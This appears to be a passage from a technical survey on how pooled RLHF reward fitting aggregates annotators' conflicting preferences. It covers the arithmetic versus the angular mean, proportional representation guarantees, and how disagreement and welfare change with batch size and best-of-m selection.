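A linear reward has one weight per feature and not one score per item, so it can't match every item's wins. Write $\delta$ for a pair's difference vector, $p(\delta)$ for the share of annotators who choose the first item, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function. The condition for the best fit, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use to analyse RLHF, becomes

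$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\langle w, \delta\rangle)\,\delta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(\delta)\,\delta\big].$$

For each feature, the fit makes the total in the model's predicted choices equal the total in the annotators' actual choices. If annotators' choices favour detail by a certain amount on average, the predicted choices favour it by the same amount. If every item has its own feature, this reduces to the earlier condition on wins.

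Suppose that the difference vectors follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and that annotators answer without noise. A share $\alpha_i$ of them have the unit preference vector $u_i$ and choose the first item exactly when $\langle u_i, \delta \rangle$ is positive. Averaged over all pairs, the parts of $\delta$ at right angles to $u_i$ cancel, because each is as likely to be positive as negative whichever item the annotator chooses. Only the part along $u_i$ remains, and its average size is the same for every type of annotator. The right side of the condition is therefore a positive constant times $\sum_i \alpha_i u_i$.

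The same symmetry applies to the left side. The model's predictions depend on $\delta$ only through $\langle w, \delta \rangle$, so everything at right angles to $w$ cancels and the left side points along $w$. For the two sides to be equal,

$$w \;\propto\; \sum_i \alpha_i u_i,$$

where $\propto$ means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The pooled fit finds the arithmetic mean of people's unit preference vectors, weighted by their shares of the population, without ever estimating any individual's vector. The argument uses only symmetry, so it works for any spherically symmetric distribution of difference vectors.

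If the features are correlated, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the same calculation gives

$$w \;\propto\; \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i\, u_i}{\sqrt{u_i^\top \Sigma\, u_i}}.$$

The denominator is the typical size of the score differences that annotator $i$ sees. An annotator who cares mostly about a feature that hardly varies in the training pairs has a small denominator, which makes their vector in the sum longer.

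The length of $w$ reflects how much people agree. If everyone has the same vector, the loss keeps falling as $w$ gets longer, so there is no finite best fit. As disagreement grows, the fitted vector shrinks, and it is zero when two equal groups want exactly opposite things.

### A 60/40 split

If 60 per cent of annotators share one vector and 40 per cent share another, 170 degrees away, the mean vector has a component of $0.6 + 0.4\cos 170^\circ = 0.206$ along the majority's vector and $0.4 \sin 170^\circ = 0.069$ at right angles to it. The fit therefore points about 19 degrees away from the majority's vector and 151 degrees away from the minority's. By the wedge formula in the previous section, the majority agrees with 90 per cent of the reward's pairwise orderings and the minority with 16 per cent.

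The minority does this badly only when the groups are almost opposites:

| Angle between the groups | Fit's angle from the majority | Majority agrees | Minority agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 23° | 87% | 80% |
| 90° | 34° | 81% | 69% |
| 120° | 41° | 77% | 56% |
| 150° | 38° | 79% | 38% |
| 170° | 19° | 90% | 16% |
| 180° | 0° | 100% | 0% |

When the two groups' vectors are up to about 147 degrees apart, the minority agrees with at least 40 per cent of the fit's orderings, which matches its share of the population. At wider angles the vectors nearly cancel, and the remainder of the majority's vector sets the fit's direction, so the result is very sensitive to the groups' relative sizes. If two equal groups were 170 degrees apart, the fit would lie halfway between them and each would agree with 53 per cent of its orderings. Moving a tenth of the population from one group to the other would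 reduce the smaller group's agreement to 16 per cent.

Baharav and colleagues use the 180-degree case to prove that the arithmetic mean gives minorities the worst possible guarantee, since the reward then always matches the majority's preferences. The angular mean, which minimizes squared angles instead of squared distances, avoids this failure. However, people in their datasets typically disagreed by much less than 180 degrees.

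### Noisy annotators count for less

An annotator who gives the wrong answer on a random 10 per cent of pairs has 80 per cent as much influence on the direction of the fit as one who never errs, because each wrong answer also cancels a right one. An annotator who answers by coin flip has no effect on the direction.

Bradley–Terry noise is different because its errors fall mostly on close pairs, which contribute little to the sum. If an annotator's preference vector has length $\ell$, and difference vectors have a standard deviation of one in every direction, the annotator's share in the mean is multiplied by

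$$k(\ell) = \sqrt{2\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,\sigma(\ell Z)\big],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With a length of 1, the annotator chooses the item with the higher utility 67 per cent of the time and counts 52 per cent as much as a noiseless annotator. With a length of 3, the figures are 84 and 86 per cent.

This can reverse the outcome. Suppose that in the 170-degree example the majority's vectors have length 1, while the minority answers without noise. The majority's share in the mean falls from 0.6 to 0.31, below the minority's 0.4, and the fit moves to 30 degrees from the minority's vector. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the majority's answers are noisy. If the majority hardly cares about these pairs, a reward that favors the people who do care may be right. If the majority is merely working in a hurry, the fit favors the minority because they answered more carefully.

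When everyone's answers are very noisy, $k(\ell)$ is proportional to $\ell$, so each person's pull on the fit is proportional to the length of their preference vector, which measures how strongly they care. The fit then points along the mean of these vectors, which Wojtowicz and colleagues show is the direction that maximizes average utility. Noiseless answers carry no information about strength. If the minority in the 170-degree example cared twice as much as the majority, the best direction for average utility would be 26 degrees from the minority's vector, but a fit to noiseless answers would stay 19 degrees from the majority's.

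### What pooled answers leave out

Part of the problem is in the data rather than the fit. As the first section showed, pooled answers can look the same whether people form firmly opposed groups or are nearly indifferent, so a developer who wants to protect a minority can't tell from those answers whether one exists.

Pooled answers also don't determine average utility, which Shirali and colleagues argue is the right target for a single reward. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, so they require that it not change the combined order of items either. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities meets this requirement, and equal weights give the average. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off person doesn't meet it, because adding a constant can change who is worst off.

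This argument is weaker than it appears. It takes the scale of each person's utility from the Bradley–Terry model, so a person who answers more consistently counts as caring more. It also applies only to rules that combine utilities one item at a time. A developer who measures everyone's utility from a common starting point, such as the result of choosing at random, can sensibly ask who is worst off.

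If average utility is the target, anonymous comparisons aren't enough to find it. Shirali and colleagues construct two equally common types of annotator who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Both types value item B at 0. One prefers A to B with probability $2/3 + \tau$ and the other with probability $2/3 - \tau$, where $\tau$ is any number between 0 and 1/3. Overall, two thirds of answers favour A whatever $\tau$ is. But the average utility of A is

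$$\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{4/9 - \tau^2}{1/9 - \tau^2},$$

which is 0.73 when $\tau = 0.1$ and 1.41 when $\tau = 0.3$. In the second case, one type is almost certain of its choice, and near certainty requires a very large difference in utility.

Combining two such populations makes it impossible to learn even which item has the higher average utility. Suppose half the people are the two types with $\tau = 0.3$, and the other half are the two types with $\tau = 0.1$ and with A and B swapped, so that two thirds of the second half's answers favour B. Overall, the answers split evenly, but A's average utility is 0.34 higher than B's. Swapping A and B throughout gives the same even split, with B ahead by 0.34. No method that uses only the answers can tell these populations apart. The later section on distortion covers how much utility can be lost as a result.

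Here too, two answers from the same person help. If the answers are independent once we know the person's type, the chance that a random annotator chooses A over B twice is $4/9 + \tau^2$. That is 45 per cent in the first population and 53 per cent in the second. Shirali and colleagues use such paired answers to estimate how much utilities vary between people, then correct the loss for that variation. They also prove that a very broad class of estimators can't recover the variation from anonymous answers, however many there are.

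If every type answers each pair, we can recover average utility exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when all the types agree, the log odds that they agree on A rather than B equal the sum of their utility differences. Training only on unanimous answers therefore recovers the average, but it discards every disagreement. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that learns the average directly must discard the disagreements. The alternative is to fit a reward for each type and average the rewards.

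They tested the unanimous method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on real chatbot responses with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model, which has no theoretical guarantee, agreed with this population's average-utility order on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. The unanimous method raised this to 93.9 per cent. The comparison somewhat favors the unanimous method because they resampled the simulated answers until the three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

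### Structured disagreement and noise

Pooled pairwise comparisons also don't show how disagreement is organized. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations ranking items A, B and C. In the first, all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so a pooled fit gives all three items the same score in each, although the first population looks like random noise and the second consists of two opposed camps.

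Asking people for their favourite of the three items distinguishes the two populations. In the first, a third of the people choose each item. In the second, half choose A, half choose C, and nobody chooses B. Ouaguenouni and colleagues organize such data in what they call a plurality matrix, which records, for every subset of items, the share of people who rank each member first within that subset. For subsets of two, these are the ordinary pairwise shares.

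Some common measures of disagreement need subsets of three. One is the variance of an item's rank across people:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \sum_{B} p_{AB}(1 - p_{AB}) + \sum_{B \ne C} \big(p_{ABC} - p_{AB}\,p_{AC}\big).$$

Here $p_{AB}$ is the share who prefer A to B, and $p_{ABC}$ is the share who prefer A to both B and C. The sums run over the other items, and the second sum counts each pair of them in both orders. For item A, the formula gives 2/3 in the first population and 1 in the second. For B in the second population, it gives 0, since everyone there ranks B in the middle.

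For any size $k$, Ouaguenouni and colleagues construct two populations whose favourites match in every subset of up to $k$ items but differ in some subset of $k + 1$ items.

Pairwise shares determine everything else in two exceptional cases. One is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings by giving each item a single strength for the entire population. It is little help here because it assumes there are no separate types of annotator. The other is single-peaked preferences, where the items lie along a known line and each person likes an item less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If A, B and C are a short, a medium and a long answer, and preferences are single-peaked, the 50 to 50 splits are possible only if B is nobody's favourite, which rules out the first population.

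The missing information can be easy to collect. Two comparisons per annotator, A with B and A with C, are enough to estimate the share who prefer A to both, and Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that no method can do it with fewer. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at a time, so their answers already contained this information, but the pooled loss discarded it by treating each ranking as separate pairs.

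### Who gains from a pooled fit

Wojtowicz and colleagues work out what the fit does to each person's welfare when utilities are linear. They consider a model that chooses between two items at random, with the probabilities that its reward predicts, and they measure a person's welfare as the gain over tossing a coin. They define the model's impact as

$$\psi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\sigma(\langle w, \delta\rangle) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,\delta\big],$$

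the average amount by which its choices shift each feature. A person with preference vector $\theta$ then gains $\langle \theta, \psi \rangle$, so the impact vector is all we need to calculate everyone's welfare.

The condition for the best linear fit determines this vector. If the model faces the same distribution of pairs as in training, its impact equals that of the much simpler procedure of picking a random annotator for each pair and following that person's answer. Each person's expected welfare is the same under both procedures, even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the population badly.

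In the 170-degree example with noiseless annotators, the majority gets 21 per cent of the gain it would get if the model always followed the majority's preferences. The minority gets −19 per cent on the same measure, which is worse than if the model chose by coin toss. These figures are small because the model chooses with some randomness. If it always picks the item with the higher reward, the majority gets 95 per cent and the minority −88 per cent. The fitted reward is the same in both cases, so most of the harm to the minority comes from how strongly the developer optimizes that reward.

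The same distinction explains an apparent conflict over whether annotators have a reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that they do, because voters can manipulate a Borda count, for instance by ranking a strong rival of their favourite last. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that annotators in pooled RLHF have no reason to lie when their honest answers are noiseless. In their setting, a false answer only makes the model a little more likely to choose the item the annotator likes less in similar pairs. When a developer instead picks the single highest-scoring item, a few false answers can change the winner. In either setting, annotators whose honest answers would be noisy can gain by answering more consistently.

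Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted preference vectors to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving-car dilemmas and language-model responses. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in how strongly they held their preferences. In the self-driving-car and language-model data, they also differed in the direction of their preferences. Following a randomly chosen annotator can in theory lose nearly all the achievable average utility, but it lost only a limited part in these four datasets.

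In the data on language-model responses, from 2,387 annotators, both the pooled fit and the reward that maximized average utility left some people worse off than random choice would. Because welfare is linear in the impact vector, a developer can require a minimum welfare for each person and still solve the problem with standard methods. In this dataset, such minimums removed the harm but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it further. A small number of annotators, those the model would otherwise have harmed most, accounted for that drop. To set these minimums, the developer needs each person's preference vector and so has to record who gave which answer.

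## A fixed linear rule that gives each group its share

When two groups want nearly opposite things, a pooled fit follows the larger group almost everywhere, because it finds the mean of people's unit preference vectors. A developer who knows each type's vector and its share of the population could choose the weights differently. Baharav and colleagues ask whether some fixed set of weights always agrees with every type in proportion to its share. It isn't obvious that one exists, because a linear reward applies the same weights every time and could overrule the same people repeatedly. Earlier work on fairness over many decisions, such as *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), usually lets the rule change between decisions, and often lets it make up for past losses.

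### Individual proportionality

Let type $i$ have the unit vector $u_i$ and make up a share $\alpha_i$ of the population. The long-run individual proportionality of a reward $w$ is

$$\mathrm{IP}(w) = \min_i \frac{1 - \mathrm{dis}(w, u_i)}{\alpha_i}.$$

The numerator is the proportion of pairs on which the reward agrees with type $i$, averaged over many batches. A level of at least 1 means every type gets its share.

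No rule can guarantee a level above 1. If two equal groups have opposite vectors, any ordering of a pair agrees with exactly one group, so at least one group agrees with at most half of the orderings.

The arithmetic mean's guaranteed level is zero, whatever the distribution of items. When two groups of unequal size are exact opposites, the smaller one shortens the mean but doesn't change its direction.

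Proportionality is a weak standard because even coin tosses can meet it. Ordering every pair by coin toss would agree with everyone half the time, which gives each type its share as long as no type makes up more than half the population. Pairs on which everyone agrees also count towards each type's share. A stricter test counts only contested pairs, those that two groups order differently. Feffer and colleagues found that, under the arithmetic mean, a minority wins less than its share of these pairs, and the shortfall grows with the angle between the groups. With a 60/40 split, the minority wins 39 per cent of contested pairs when the groups are 60 degrees apart and 11 per cent when they are 170 degrees apart.

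### The angular mean

Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, the direction that minimizes the weighted sum of squared angles to people's vectors:

$$w_{\text{ang}} = \arg\min_{\|w\| = 1} \sum_i \alpha_i\, \theta_i(w)^2,$$

where $\theta_i(w)$ is the angle between $w$ and $u_i$. The arithmetic mean minimizes the same sum with squared straight-line distances, $2 - 2\cos\theta_i$, in place of squared angles.

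The arithmetic and angular means differ in how strongly a distant type pulls on them. A type's pull on the arithmetic mean is proportional to $\sin\theta_i$, so it is greatest at 90 degrees and is zero at 180. A type 170 degrees away therefore pulls only as hard as one 10 degrees away. On the angular mean, the pull is proportional to the angle itself, so the type at 170 degrees pulls 17 times as hard as the one at 10.

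With two types, the angular mean lies on the arc between them, and its angle from the majority is the minority's share of the full angle. In the 60/40 example at 170 degrees, it lies 68 degrees from the majority and 102 from the minority. The majority agrees with 62 per cent of the rule's orderings and the minority with 43 per cent, compared with 90 and 16 per cent under the pooled fit. Each group gets its preferred ordering on a share of the contested pairs equal to its share of the population.

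| Angle between the groups | Majority agrees, angular mean | Minority agrees, angular mean | Minority agrees, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 90° | 80% | 70% | 69% |
| 120° | 73% | 60% | 56% |
| 150° | 67% | 50% | 38% |
| 170° | 62% | 43% | 16% |
| 180° | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The angular mean is also less sensitive to the groups' sizes. When the groups' preference directions are 170 degrees apart, moving from an even split to 60/40 lowers the smaller group's agreement from 53 to 43 per cent with the angular mean, and from 53 to 16 per cent with the arithmetic mean.

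This protection reduces the majority's gain. Suppose the developer always picks the higher-scoring item of a pair. At 170 degrees, the majority then gets 37 per cent of the gain over a coin toss that its own vector would give it. The minority gets −21 per cent, so it is still worse off than with a coin toss. Under the arithmetic mean, the figures are 95 and −88 per cent. If everyone cares equally strongly, the average gain is 14 per cent, down from 22 per cent under the arithmetic mean.

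The result is stranger when the groups are exact opposites. Suppose the features are detail and caution, and the majority wants only detail while the minority wants only brevity. The angular mean gives detail a weight of 0.31 and caution a weight of either 0.95 or −0.95, and an arbitrary tie-break decides whether caution is favoured or penalized. Each group gets its share because the reward sorts responses mostly by caution, which neither group cares about.

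### Why no type can be too far away

The main theorem says that the angular mean satisfies

$$\theta_i(w_{\text{ang}}) \le (1 - \alpha_i) \cdot 180^\circ$$

for every type, with any number of types and features. For spherically symmetric items, the wedge formula turns this limit on the angle into a guarantee that every type gets at least its share. Baharav and colleagues credit the two-feature version, in which all the vectors lie on a circle, to Hotz and Huckemann (2011), in *Intrinsic Means on the Circle*.

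The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the angle $\ell$ between the angular mean $w$ and type $i$'s direction $u_i$ is larger than the theorem allows. Consider the great circle through $w$ and $u_i$, which is the circle on the sphere that passes through both and shares the sphere's centre. Moving along it from $w$, away from $u_i$, by $t = 360^\circ \times \alpha_i$ goes past the point opposite $u_i$ and ends closer to $u_i$ than before, on the other side. If this new direction $w'$ has a lower sum of squared angles, $w$ was not the angular mean.

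Other types may now be further away, so the proof needs a limit on how much further. For each type $j$, consider the triangle with corners $w$, $w'$ and $u_j$. Toponogov's theorem says that if a spherical and a flat triangle have two sides and the angle between them in common, the third side of the spherical one is no longer than that of the flat one. The law of cosines for flat triangles therefore gives an upper limit:

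$$\theta_j(w')^2 \le \theta_j(w)^2 + t^2 + 2t\,\theta_j(w)\cos\gamma_j,$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the angle at $w$ between the directions towards $u_i$ and $u_j$. Baharav and colleagues show that this limit also holds when the move is longer than half the circle.

The cosines would be awkward to bound one at a time, but they cancel in the sum. Because $w$ is a minimum, a tiny step along the great circle leaves the sum unchanged to first order, which means that $\sum_j \alpha_j \theta_j \cos\gamma_j = 0$. (This step requires that no type lie exactly opposite $w$. None can, because a small step along the circle in at least one of the two directions would then lower the sum.)

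For type $i$ itself, the angle at $w'$ is known exactly. Going the other way round the circle makes its square smaller than the flat formula by $720(\ell + t - 180)$, in degrees. Adding everything up, the sum of squared angles changes by at most

$$t^2 - 720\,\alpha_i(\ell + t - 180) = 720\,\alpha_i\big[(1-\alpha_i)\cdot 180 - \ell\,\big].$$

The bracket is negative, because $\ell$ was too large by assumption. So $w'$ has a lower sum than $w$, which is the contradiction.

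### What the guarantee needs

The theorem about angles doesn't depend on how the items are distributed, but converting angles into agreement rates requires the distribution to be spherically symmetric. In the 60/40 example at 170 degrees, suppose responses vary only a third as much in the direction at right angles to the majority's vector as they do along it. The angular mean puts most of its weight on that second direction, which now affects the scores much less. The majority's agreement rises to 78 per cent and the minority's falls to 24, far below its 40 per cent share.

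A developer who knows the items' covariance can correct for this, at least when the items are a stretched version of a symmetric distribution. The developer applies the stretch to the preference vectors, takes their angular mean and then reverses the stretch, which restores the guarantee. In Baharav and colleagues' tests with stretched items and real people's fitted vectors, the angular mean stayed proportional even without the correction, although most of those people had very small shares.

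The developer also has to know each person's vector, which pooled answers don't reveal. Baharav and colleagues present known vectors as a best case, because if proportional rules didn't exist even then, there would be no point in looking for them with less information. Small errors in the final weights do little harm. If a reward is within an angle $\gamma$ of the angular mean, the share of pairs on which it agrees with each type is at most $\gamma/180^\circ$ lower than the mean's, so an error of 9 degrees reduces agreement with any type by at most 5 percentage points.

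The same result explains when an ordinary pooled fit is good enough. If everyone's vector is within an angle $R < 90^\circ$ of some common direction, the angle between the arithmetic and angular means is at most

$$\arctan\frac{2R - \sin 2R}{\cos R},$$

with $2R$ in radians. For $R = 20^\circ$ this is 3.4 degrees, or less than 2 percentage points of agreement.

Errors in the inputs can matter more when opinions are widely spread. For two features, Hotz and Huckemann show that the standard error of an angular mean estimated from a sample is proportional to $1/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the density of people directly opposite the mean divided by the density if vectors were spread evenly round the circle. At $q = 0.5$ the standard error is double what it would be with nobody opposite. *A Lower Bound for Estimating Fréchet Means* (2024) notes that some distributions on the circle or the sphere have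 more than one such mean.

The angular mean has no closed formula either, and a search for it can stop at the wrong local minimum. With two features, the 60/40 example has a second local minimum on the longer arc between the groups, 76 degrees from the majority and 114 from the minority. A rule there agrees with the majority on 58 per cent of orderings and with the minority on 37 per cent, so both get less than their share. Starting the search from the arithmetic mean avoids the problem in this case and often works in practice. Hotz and Huckemann found an exact method for directions on a circle. With $n$ equally weighted people, the mean must be one of $n$ evenly spaced directions, which a computer can check one by one.

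If people report their own vectors, they may lie. Feffer and colleagues show that, under the arithmetic mean, a majority can steer the result in any direction by reporting a suitable false vector. In the 170-degree example, it could make the reward identical to its true vector, leaving the minority with 6 per cent of orderings. The angular mean limits this because its theorem applies to whatever vectors people report, so a type that reports honestly still gets at least its share. In the same example, the majority can move the reward only from 68 to 62 degrees away from its true vector, which leaves the minority with 40 per cent.

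### The link to the Squared Kemeny rule

The Squared Kemeny rule, which combines rankings, is closely related to the angular mean. For each possible ranking, it counts the pairs ordered differently in each input ranking, squares these counts, and chooses the ranking with the smallest weighted sum. Kemeny's better-known method doesn't square the counts. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* gives an example with six hotels, ranked once by price and once by guest score. The two rankings differ on 10 pairs of hotels. With 70 per cent of the weight on price, the combined ranking follows price on 7 of these pairs and guest score on 3. Kemeny's method would return the ranking by price.

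Baharav and colleagues looked for the linear reward that minimizes the expected Squared Kemeny sum over random batches of $m$ items. Squaring the number of disagreements in a batch gives a sum of products, which match each pair of items with every pair, including itself. Disagreements on two pairs with no common item are independent, so their product averages to $(\theta_i/180^\circ)^2$, which is the angular mean's objective up to a constant. A batch of two items has only one pair, so the rule minimizes the plain sum of angles and gives the reward of the larger of two opposed groups. Pairs with no common item account for 62 per cent of the products for ten items and 92 per cent for fifty, so the best reward approaches the angular mean as batches grow.

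For more than two rankings, the Squared Kemeny rule is only roughly proportional. It can return the exact reverse of a ranking that has about 17 per cent of the weight, and *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) shows that a ranking entitled to many agreements with the rule's output can get none. These failures involve arbitrary rankings of one fixed list, whereas the theorem for the angular mean covers only linear preferences and averages over all items that might occur.

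### People who are similar but not identical

People belong to the same type only if their vectors are identical. With 404 people and 404 different vectors, the theorem guarantees that the reward agrees with each person on at least a quarter of one per cent of the orderings, so it could lie up to 179.6 degrees from any one person's vector. If 40 per cent of the population hold nearly the same view, small differences between their vectors are enough to remove the formal guarantee of a 40 per cent share.

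Whether the angular mean still protects such a group depends on how tightly the group clusters. Hotz and Huckemann work out a two-feature case in which the majority all have one vector and the minority, a share $s$ of the total, are spread evenly to either side of the opposite point. If the minority's vectors spread less than $180s$ degrees to each side, the angular mean lies $180s$ degrees from the majority's vector, as it would if the minority all had the same vector, and the minority agree on average with a share $s$ of the angular mean's orderings. If they spread further, the angular mean is the majority's vector.

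The limit is 72 degrees for a minority of 40 per cent, which is a very loose cluster, but only 18 degrees for one of 10 per cent. A 10 per cent minority that spreads 20 degrees to each side gets an average agreement of less than 6 per cent. Two of its members are 13 degrees apart on average, closer than the average pair in any of the three datasets that Baharav and colleagues analysed, so the minority isn't unusually diverse. Adding features doesn't help much. With very many features, the limit is about 55 degrees for a 40 per cent minority and 17 for a 10 per cent one, if each member lies at the same angle from the opposite point, in a random direction.

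These failures happen only when some people are almost directly opposed to the majority. With two features, if nobody is near the point opposite the angular mean, the angular mean is the ordinary average of people's angles, and moving every member of a group to the group's average angle would not change it.

A weaker guarantee applies to any group, however varied its members are. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* proves that, for long rankings, a group with a share $s$ of the population disagrees with the result on at most about $1/(2\sqrt{s})$ of pairs on average. The proof relies on the fact that the chosen ranking must do at least as well as a random one. The same argument works for the angular mean when there are many features. It guarantees a 40 per cent group an average agreement of at least about 21 per cent, but guarantees nothing to groups that make up a quarter of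 the population or less.

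## How disagreement changes with batch size

The angular mean's guarantee holds on average over all possible pairs of items. In use, however, a reward model scores one batch at a time. It may rank nine responses, or score 100 and return the best. How well the output matches an annotator's preferences then depends on how many items are in the batch, which items they are, and whether the application uses the whole ranking or only the top item.

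### Expected disagreement and the worst batch

A batch of $m$ items contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. If the items are independent draws from one distribution, two preference vectors $u$ and $v$ have the same chance of disagreeing on each pair, so the expected number of disagreements is

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\,\mathrm{dis}(u, v).$$

The expected number of disagreements is the number of pairs times the disagreement rate, even though some pairs share items, because expected values add even when the terms are dependent. For spherically symmetric items, two people whose vectors are 60 degrees apart have a disagreement rate of a third. On average, they disagree on about 15 of the 45 pairs in a batch of ten and about 1,650 of the 4,950 pairs in a batch of 100. The expected number grows roughly with the square of the batch size, while the expected share stays at a third.

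The worst batch of any size produces much more disagreement than this. Unless two people's weight vectors point in exactly the same direction, there is some line along which one person's utility rises while the other's falls, and they rank a batch of items on that line in opposite orders. For example, the weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) on detail and caution are only 22 degrees apart. If each response in a series has 2 more units of detail than the one before and 3 fewer of caution, each step is worth 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 to the first person and 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 to the second, so they disagree on every pair, however long the series is.

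Such batches could plausibly occur, since the responses to one prompt may differ mainly in a single trade-off. If every batch lay on a line, and the lines pointed in random directions, two people 60 degrees apart would agree completely on two thirds of the batches and disagree completely on the rest, so their expected disagreement would still be a third.

Complete reversals are rare when items are independent. With three normally distributed items and vectors 60 degrees apart, the two rankings are identical 33 per cent of the time and completely reversed 7 per cent of the time. With ten items, the chance of a complete reversal is at most about 1 per cent, by the bound in the next part.

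### How close a typical batch comes to the average

A batch contains many pairs, but pairs that have an item in common are dependent, so the share of disagreements settles down more slowly than it would if all the pairs were independent. If one person loves response A and another hates it, they will probably disagree about A and B and about A and C. At 60 degrees, with normally distributed items, a disagreement about A and B raises the chance of one about A and C from 33 to 40 per cent.

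Baharav and colleagues handle this dependence with a standard method for U-statistics, which are averages over all the pairs (or larger subsets) in a sample. Shuffle the items, then pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. These $m/2$ pairs have no items in common, so they are independent. Every pair in the batch turns up equally often over all possible shuffles, so the average of the shuffled pairs' disagreement rates is the rate for the whole batch. Averaging these rates can't make them more spread out, which means that the whole batch obeys any bound of this type that holds for $m/2$ independent pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for such averages, then gives

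$$P\big(|\text{share} - \mathrm{dis}(u,v)| \ge s\big) \le 2e^{-2\lfloor m/2 \rfloor s^2},$$

where $\lfloor m/2 \rfloor$ is $m/2$ rounded down.

In a batch of 200, the chance that the share differs from its expected value by 15 percentage points or more is at most $2e^{-4.5}$, or about 2 per cent. In a batch of ten, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Even the bound for a deviation in one direction is 80 per cent.

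The bound is also loose for large batches. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis give the reason in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*: a bound proved this way would be equally true for someone who used only half as many pairs as there are items. The extra pairs reduce the spread, even though they overlap.

For normally distributed items, the exact spread is known. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give the variance of Kendall's tau, the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Dividing it by four gives the variance of the disagreement share:

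$$\frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\left[1 - \frac{4S_1^2}{\pi^2} + 2(m-2)\left(\frac{1}{9} - \frac{4S_2^2}{\pi^2}\right)\right],$$

with $S_1 = \arcsin(\cos\theta)$ and $S_2 = \arcsin(\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\theta)$. At 60 degrees, the results are:

| Batch size | Pairs | Expected disagreements | Standard deviation of the share, in points | The same for $m/2$ independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 47 | 47 |
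| 10 | 45 | 15 | 11 | 21 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1,650 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 6,633 | 2.1 | 4.7 |

A deviation of 15 points in a batch of 200 is more than seven standard deviations, so in practice it never happens. In a batch of ten, it happens about one time in five, by a normal approximation. The average disagreement rate is therefore not a reliable guide to a single batch of ten.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require normally distributed items. But both calculations assume that the items in every batch are independent draws from the same distribution, and a language model's responses to different prompts are not. As the batch for one prompt grows, its disagreement share settles at the rate for that prompt, which may be far from the average over all prompts. If the responses to each prompt lie on a line, the disagreement share is either 0 or 1 for a batch of 1,000, just as it is for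 a batch of two.

### When only the top item is used

Developers often generate a batch of responses, score them all and return only the one with the highest reward. Most of the pairwise orderings then have no effect on the user, so the relevant measure is how much an annotator likes the returned response.

Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward's vector $w$ and the annotator's vector $u$ both have length 1. Any item $x$ splits into a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it:

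$$x = \langle w, x\rangle\, w + z.$$

The reward chooses on the basis of $\langle w, x\rangle$ alone. The remainder $z$ is independent of this score, so it still averages zero in the chosen item. If $\mu_m$ is the expected value of the largest of $m$ standard normal draws, the expected chosen item is $\mu_m w$, and its expected utility to the annotator is

$$\mu_m \langle u, w\rangle = \mu_m \cos\theta.$$

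An annotator who chose personally would get an expected utility of $\mu_m$, the best achievable. Choosing by the reward therefore keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of that utility, whatever the batch size. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) uses the same decomposition for a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the result.

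At 60 degrees the fraction is one half. With ten items, $\mu_m$ is 1.54, so the gain and the loss are each 0.77 standard deviations of the annotator's utility. With 100 items, $\mu_m$ is 2.51, and the gain and the loss are each 1.25. Both grow roughly with the square root of $\log m$, because $\mu_m$ is at most $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ and approaches it in very large batches.

The annotator keeps half of the utility even though the reward rarely picks the annotator's favourite from a large batch. At 60 degrees, the two choices match 67 per cent of the time in batches of two and 53 per cent in batches of three, and the chance of a match falls towards zero as the batch grows. Measuring the annotator's loss by how often the choices match would therefore exaggerate it.

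Larger batches harm people whose vectors are more than 90 degrees from the reward. For them $\cos\theta$ is negative, so the chosen response is worse on average than a random one, which has an expected utility of zero. In the previous sections' example, groups of 60 and 40 per cent have vectors 170 degrees apart. Under the pooled fit, the minority's expected utility is −1.35 when the response is chosen from ten and −2.20 when it is chosen from 100. Under the angular mean, it is −0.32 and −0.52. With either reward, each extra response raises the majority's expected utility and lowers the minority's.

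If the features are correlated, the same derivation works with the adjusted angle $\theta_\Sigma$, which accounts for the items' covariance. The fraction $\cos\theta$ also holds for any other spherically symmetric distribution, because the component perpendicular to $w$ still averages zero. The loss does not grow steadily for every distribution. If detail and caution are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and everyone gives both a positive weight, a large enough batch will contain a response close to 1 on both. Everyone is then nearly satisfied, and the loss falls towards zero. With normally distributed features, the loss keeps growing because there is always a more extreme response with a little less of one feature and a lot more of another.

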